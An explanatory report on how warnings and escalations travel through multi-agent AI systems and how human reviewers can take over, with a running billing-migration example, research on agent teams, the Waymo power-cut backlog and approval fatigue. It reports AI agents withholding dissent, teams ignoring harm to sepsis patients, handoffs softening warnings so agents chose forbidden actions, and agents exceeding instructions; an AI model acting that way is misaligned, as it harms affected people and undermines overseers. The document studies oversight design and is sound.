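Agents that discuss a question as a group may also keep their doubts to themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents told the group with what they answered in private. In their model, a group can recover from a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent less often than

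γ / (γ + a)

γ is how strongly open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, and a is how often agents that go along with the majority also adopt the majority's view in private. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the limit is 55%. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and made discussion more useful. Reasoning models spoke up more often but also adopted the majority's view more readily, so speaking up was not always enough.

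### Nine agents and one sepsis program

An agent in a team may fail to act on a problem that it would deal with when working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this with five Claude models. In their first task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

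No program could meet both the safety and savings goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. A second task, a news recommender, had a limit on misinformation that conflicted with a target for views. In a third, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some with unethical requests, and a language model graded the ethics.

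For the two programming tasks, the researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, usually with about 30 runs per model and design. The manager gave each programmer one module, and the programmers had no contact with one another. A model's results on one task are a poor guide to how its teams will behave on another. On the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. In consulting, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 and generally smaller with the other models.

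Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a shared problem because others could deal with it. To measure this, they had Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript and record whether any agent had

- tested the complete program on real data
- seen that it harmed patients
- tried to fix the harm, left the repair to somebody else, or argued that it needed none

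Sonnet had to support each "yes" with a quotation. With Mythos Preview, teams tested less often than single agents, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found, although any one of nine agents could have done so.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on safety in the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and fixing, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so these behaviours explained 84% of it. On the recommender they explained only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The 84% is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the team designs but not the behaviours.

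They then changed the teams. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the original team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The specification was a document on the safety of the whole system, which the manager wrote before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, testing, discovering and fixing problems explained 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The researchers infer that the specification instead made programmers more cautious within their own modules. This difference would explain why combining the two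 was the most reliable change. Neither was dependable alone, since the lead hardly helped on the recommender.

Group chat closed most of the sepsis gap with Mythos Preview but none of it with Opus 4.6. The chat gave agents a place to raise concerns but made none of them responsible for those concerns. Agents' reviews of one another's work were also unreliable, even when the prompt told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The study doesn't analyse why, but one likely reason is that a reviewer could only approve a module or send it back, whereas the lead could repair any module.

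Another version required programmers to escalate every safety concern to the manager, and it didn't close the sepsis gap either. Requiring agents to report problems achieves little if nobody runs the complete program, and this manager could read files but not edit them. In the migration, one subagent could be responsible for comparing credits across all 400 accounts, with permission to pause any of them. All of this evidence comes from Claude models. The teams were not overloaded, so agents can fail to take responsibility for a problem even when the manager has time to spare.

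### Half the warnings after three layers

If each of three layers passes on 80% of the warnings it receives, the share that arrives is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Of 20 warnings, about ten reach a person. To deliver 19 of them, each layer would have to pass on 98.3%.

Even 80% may be too high. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write reports on the evidence submitted to British parliamentary inquiries. The researchers had added two limitations, such as a small sample, to some of the witnesses' claims. When the reports cited these claims, they left out both limitations 20% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. If each of three layers did so at the highest rate, only about 4% of the claims would reach the top with either limitation.

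An agent can also pass on a warning but weaken it so that the next agent no longer treats it as a reason to stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that correctly reports a missing security approval. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. When handoffs deferred responsibility for such a problem, 76.7% of the warnings no longer worked as a barrier, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. After several simulated rounds of compression, 97.2% of the warnings no longer worked as a barrier.

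Summaries seem especially likely to omit warnings. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries in real programming sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), the orchestrator received only a subagent's final response, which might not mention that a source had failed to open. When a website refused access, single agents answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for systems that delegated the search.

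Some reports arrive too late. In one test of *ArcticSwarm*, 5.5% of 9,016 subagent tasks were still running when the orchestrator gave its final answer.

A higher-level agent doesn't necessarily act on a warning that the agent below it has overruled. Xie and colleagues also had one agent recommend whether to accept a research paper and a second make the decision. Three vague reviews opposed a single detailed one that agreed with the paper's real outcome. The final decision followed the vague majority in 20% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The second agent had the same paper and reviews as the first, but agreed with the first agent's recommendation in 933 of 944 decisions. The models would have reached the majority's verdict on some papers without any reviews, but on average they followed the majority 17 percentage points more often than their own reading of the papers would explain.

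### Three ways to get a warning through

A direct channel lets a subagent write to a person without going through the orchestrator. If it delivers 80% of warnings and the three-layer route works independently alongside it, the share that arrives by at least one route is

1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.512) = 0.90

This is only arithmetic, and both routes fail if the subagent never notices the problem. Zhou and colleagues' message experiments show that a second route is valuable, although theirs carried evidence between agents.

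Structured warning fields keep the warning separate from the summary. Sun and colleagues use four, which in the migration could read "stop", "find out whether the credit is a duplicate", "accounts department" and "leave the account in the old system". Restoring all four to damaged handoffs reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The stop label mattered most. In a separate test, adding it alone also reduced the rate to zero, while adding only the second field, the unmet condition, left it at 73.4%.

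Ordinary code should copy these fields upwards unchanged. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) is consistent with this, since most of the loss in its handoff chains came from summarising earlier summaries. The loss disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the original record.

Fields contain only what agents put into them. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator turned the user's requirements into rules that code could check. In tests that included deliberate tampering, the code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model checking the same runs caught 59.0%. When the researchers supplied a perfect list of rules, no unsafe decisions remained, so the earlier errors had come from the orchestrator's list.

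Automatic triggers can escalate a problem that an agent hasn't noticed. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on invented healthcare cases. Even with a prompt that stressed the danger of staying silent, the models missed 32% to 97% of the escalations they should have made. When software outside the models searched the text for contradictions, missing information and danger signs, and could overrule the model's choice, the misses fell to between 12% and 24%.

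These escalation triggers relied on set phrases. When Zheng and colleagues reworded 30 of the phrases, the software recognised none of them. The migration can instead use triggers based on counts and time limits, such as two equal credits for one customer, a third failed attempt at an account, or a warning that has been pending for five minutes. A limit on failed attempts would also have stopped the accounting agent that kept retrying a corrupted record.

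| Point of loss | Direct channel | Structured fields | Automatic triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | No help | No help | Help if a rule covers the problem |
| Not reported | Helps only if the agent uses it | Help if the agent has to fill them in | Help if a rule covers the problem |
| Summarised away | Helps | Help | Help |
| Queued too long | Helps, unless the person has a queue too | Help if code sorts by them | Help, with a time limit |
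| Overruled | Helps | Help if code enforces "stop" | Help if they alert a person |

### What easier escalation costs

All three remedies can send people more false alarms. Before Zheng and colleagues added their triggers, the models escalated at most 2% of the cases that didn't need it. Afterwards, they escalated between 7% and 17%. Chen and colleagues tried a stricter check on the orchestrator's list of requirements, and it refused 11% to 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

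Suppose eight of the 400 accounts have a serious problem, and a trigger catches 84% of these and wrongly flags 15.5% of the rest. A person then receives about seven real warnings and 61 false ones. At $20 each, the 68 checks cost about $1,360 and prevent more than $13,000 in losses, so the trigger is well worth having even though nine in ten of its alarms are false.

Following the escalation rule leads to many needless questions. If a subagent asks whenever its chance of error is 1%, 99 of every 100 questions will be needless. Those 100 questions cost $2,000, the same as the one error they prevent. A high share of needless questions therefore doesn't prove that an agent asks too often.

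This holds only while a question costs $20. If the person has a backlog, each new question also delays the others, and the cost may be $100. The threshold then rises to 5%, and subagents should settle some problems that they would have escalated without the backlog. False alarms alone can create a backlog, so the number of warnings a system sends has to depend on how many its reviewers can handle.

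## Can a person take over when the agents hand off?

A handoff transfers a task and its state from agents to a person, who becomes responsible for it. It works only if someone is free, can understand the situation in time, and still knows how to do the work. A company therefore has to plan for its reviewers' limits as well as the orchestrator's.

### Ten reviewers for 300 subagents

Suppose a company runs 25 systems like the billing migration, with 300 subagents in all. Each subagent escalates a problem once every four hours on average, and a person needs six minutes to settle it. That makes 75 escalations an hour, or 450 minutes of work, which keeps 7.5 people busy. If reviewers should be busy no more than 80% of the time, the company needs 7.5 / 0.8 ≈ 9.4 people, which rounds up to ten.

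The table shows why the slack matters. Its figures use the same assumptions about random arrivals and varying handling times as those for the orchestrator's queue, except that several reviewers share one queue. The last two columns describe a shared outage in which all 300 subagents escalate at once.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait on a normal day | Time to answer 300 at once | Time until the queue is clear |
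|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 10 minutes | 3.8 hours | 11 hours |
| 9 | 83% | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours | 7 hours |
| 10 | 75% | 44 seconds | 3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 15 | 50% | Under a second | 2 hours | 2.8 hours |

Ten people need three hours to answer the 300 escalations alone (300 × 6 / 10 = 180 minutes). Clearing the queue takes longer because subagents that receive an answer go back to work and run into new problems. With b subagents waiting, (300 − b) / 4 new escalations arrive each hour and ten people resolve 100, so the backlog shrinks by 25 + b / 4 an hour. It reaches zero after 4 ln 4, or about 5.5, hours.

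Grouping the questions helps much more than hiring more people, which is expensive. Fifteen reviewers would be idle half the time and still need almost three hours. If the billing provider has rejected every login, asking one question per system leaves 25 questions, which ten people can settle in about 15 minutes. The software should group only escalations with the same error from the same service, because reviewers could otherwise miss a double credit among 299 failed logins.

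### The San Francisco power cut

The clearest real case of such a surge involved Waymo's driverless cars, which send questions to people when they are uncertain, though they are not language-model agents. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers.

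According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests than usual. A car waits after sending a request until somebody answers, so some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back.

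Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though heavy traffic and other causes account for some of these. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

The filing doesn't give the number of requests or of people available to answer them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the following February, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars. They respond to requests and don't watch the cars continuously. If all 829 cars had sent a request at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people would have needed about six minutes, even with no requests from other cities.

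The city had trouble reaching Waymo too. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that city workers had to move many stalled cars, but Waymo's filing mentions only two that first responders moved.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The alert helps staff react sooner, but the regional mark relieves them more because it informs all the cars of the outage at once.

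### The ironies of automation

A reviewer who is free may still be unable to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why for people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then gets little practice. But the operator has to take control when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

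The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time. Six minutes may be enough to decide whether one credit is a duplicate, but someone taking over the whole migration, with 12 accounts half moved, may need half an hour before making a sound decision.

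Watching the system all day is not a solution. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. This seems to contradict graceful degradation. An orchestrator could hide a fault in the same way by quietly reassigning the accounts of one failing subagent after another. Progress would look almost normal until too few subagents were left. Planned degradation avoids this problem only if the system reports every step down and shows how much spare capacity remains.

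Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The company's reviewers could move a few accounts by hand each day and rehearse a full takeover on a test copy. Better automation makes this practice more important, because people who rarely step in forget more.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is an extreme example. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that the automatic flight system detected faulty airspeed readings and soon handed control to the crew. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. The accident report listed the absence of any training in flying by hand at high altitude as one contributing cause.

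### How long does a takeover take?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so a warning time based on the average leaves the slower ones in danger.

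Real warnings can be even shorter. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving their lane.

Liang and colleagues found that drivers took over better when the warning gave them more time than they needed, but worse when the extra time became excessive. One possible reason is that drivers mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

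Office work takes longer than these times in seconds because a reviewer has to read before acting, but handling times are probably just as uneven. If they average six minutes and follow the exponential distribution assumed for the queue, 37% of cases take longer than six minutes and 5% take longer than 18. A time limit set at the average would run out in those 37% of cases even if a reviewer started at once.

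### How closely do people supervise agents?

In 2025, most agents in commercial use worked under close supervision. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed the developers of 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The interviewed teams often chose such limits because they valued reliability more than autonomy.

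Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and agents now work alone for much longer. Such close supervision would also be impractical for a large hierarchy. If moving each of 400 accounts takes 30 steps, the migration takes 12,000 steps, and a person stepping in every ten steps would have to intervene 1,200 times. At one minute each, that is 20 hours of work for a ten-hour migration.

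A more recent case study, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), counted interventions per request when agents worked on two finance programs. The average was 2.9 and the median was 2, so some requests needed much more help than most. A company that hires enough reviewers only for the median request will have too few.

People supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action themselves in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action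 to watching and stepping in when necessary. Longer turns could also explain part of the increase in interruptions, because they leave more time for something to go wrong.

In the same study, when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were requests for approval. People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Reviewers therefore often have to contribute knowledge, which takes longer than approving an action.

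Among tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, 87% of those for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those for complex tasks. Claude classified the calls from limited context, so the figures exclude any review that happened later in a customer's own system.

### When approval becomes a habit

A person can approve an agent's actions without examining them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they seem to think more carefully about a whole plan than a single command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying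 close attention to what they approve after many prompts.

Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

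The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a company's staff would. Anthropic also used the results to justify making its classifier the default. Even if real reviewers caught several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss many.

Each of the ten reviewers also passes the 50 mark within a shift, settling about 7.5 escalations an hour, or 60 in eight hours. An escalation usually deserves more thought than a routine permission request, but if nine in ten are false alarms, reviewers may learn to dismiss them just as quickly.

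The contrast between plans and commands suggests asking people for fewer, larger decisions. In the migration, a reviewer could approve the plan for a batch of 48 accounts, while code checks each change against it. Planting a few known errors among the escalations would show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The company should tell reviewers about the test afterwards, because Bainbridge warns that operators lose trust in a system if somebody artificially makes it fail more often.

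A classifier reduces the number of requests, but people are still needed. It missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users will have had less practice at reviewing changes if the classifier has handled everything else.

### What should a handoff contain?

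A useful handoff lets a person continue the work without reading the agents' transcripts. It needs six things, shown in the table for the subagent that finds a $5,000 credit already in the new billing system.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Move the parent company's account without changing what the company owes or is owed |
| State | The old account is open and sends the bills; the new one is inactive and shows a $5,000 credit |
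| Actions already taken | Copied the contact details and open invoices at 2:05 p.m.; moved no credit and sent no emails |
| What is uncertain | Whether the credit in the new system is a duplicate or a second, genuine credit |
| Deadline | 6 p.m., when the next bills go out |
| If nobody answers | The account stays in the old system, which bills it as usual |

The state and actions in the handoff should come from the log and the billing systems, not from the subagent's own summary. If an action has no confirmed result, the handoff should list it as uncertain.

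The model is more useful for explaining the uncertainty. A reviewer who sees only "credit mismatch" has to work out what the question is. It is better to name the two possible explanations and the record that would distinguish them, such as a payment reference in the accounts department's files. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have drawn from raw readings, rather than the readings themselves. The handoff should include some of these predictions, for example that the customer will receive $10,000 in credit if both entries are genuine and $5,000 if one is a duplicate.

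The deadline determines how early the handoff has to happen. The latest safe time is

deadline − wait in the queue − time to understand the case − time to act

Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to understand a complicated account and six minutes to settle it before a 6 p.m. deadline. With the normal wait of about a minute, the system has to hand the account over by 5:38 p.m. During an outage with a three-hour queue, it has to do so by 2:39 p.m. The software should therefore calculate the latest handoff time from the current queue and put the cases with the least time left first. If a case can no longer meet its deadline, the software should take the default action immediately.

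Responsibility passes only when a named person accepts the handoff. If the handoff goes to a shared inbox, each reviewer may assume another has taken it. Until somebody accepts, the system should keep the account in a safe state and keep the deadline running. After acceptance, it should block the subagents from changing that account. Otherwise, the person and an agent may both correct the same balance.

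### If nobody answers

The system can wait, reverse what it has done or proceed. Which is safest depends on how far the work has gone.

| Situation | Wait | Reverse | Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subagent has found a possible duplicate credit and changed no balance | Safe, since the old system still bills the customer | Nothing to reverse | May credit the customer twice |
| The old account is closed, the new one is inactive and all balances match | The customer gets no bill | Safe if the old account can be reopened | Completes the move |
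| The new account is active, but its balance may be wrong | The next bill may be wrong | May conflict with a payment the customer has since made | The next bill may be wrong |

In the first row, waiting is the best default, but if the subagent has also closed the old account, it is best only until 6 p.m. In the second row, proceeding is reasonable because the remaining step is routine and every check has passed. The third row has no good default for the whole account, but the system can hold back the next bill to limit the harm until somebody decides.

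For a rough comparison, suppose there is an even chance that the credit is a duplicate, and a wrong credit costs $2,000. Proceeding then has an expected cost of $1,000. If leaving the account in the old system costs $2 an hour in extra work, waiting overnight for 15 hours costs $30. Proceeding would be cheaper only if the chance of a duplicate were below 1.5%.

By default, Claude Code stops and asks a person if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running with nobody present, the process ends instead. Ending the process is usually safe for a program under development, where people can inspect the files later, but a billing subagent should complete an orderly shutdown first.

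Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when shutting down is simple and cheap. If the system has to keep running, as an aircraft does, a person can take over only when there is enough time to work out what is happening. A failure that unfolds in seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argues that they shouldn't build the system.

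A default also has to be safe when every agent uses it at once. Many cars waiting at dark signals can block a city's streets, even though one would cause only a short delay. Letting the cars proceed without confirmation would keep traffic moving, but some might enter an intersection when they shouldn't. Waymo's regional mark is a compromise because it gives the cars more information before letting them rely less on people.

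Reversing has a similar weakness, because 300 subagents reopening old accounts at once could overload the old billing system. The systems should spread these reversals out, starting with the accounts whose bills are due first. They should also stop opening new accounts when the reviewers fall behind. With ten reviewers, a limit of 30 waiting escalations would keep the wait to about 18 minutes, provided the subagents already at work don't all escalate together.
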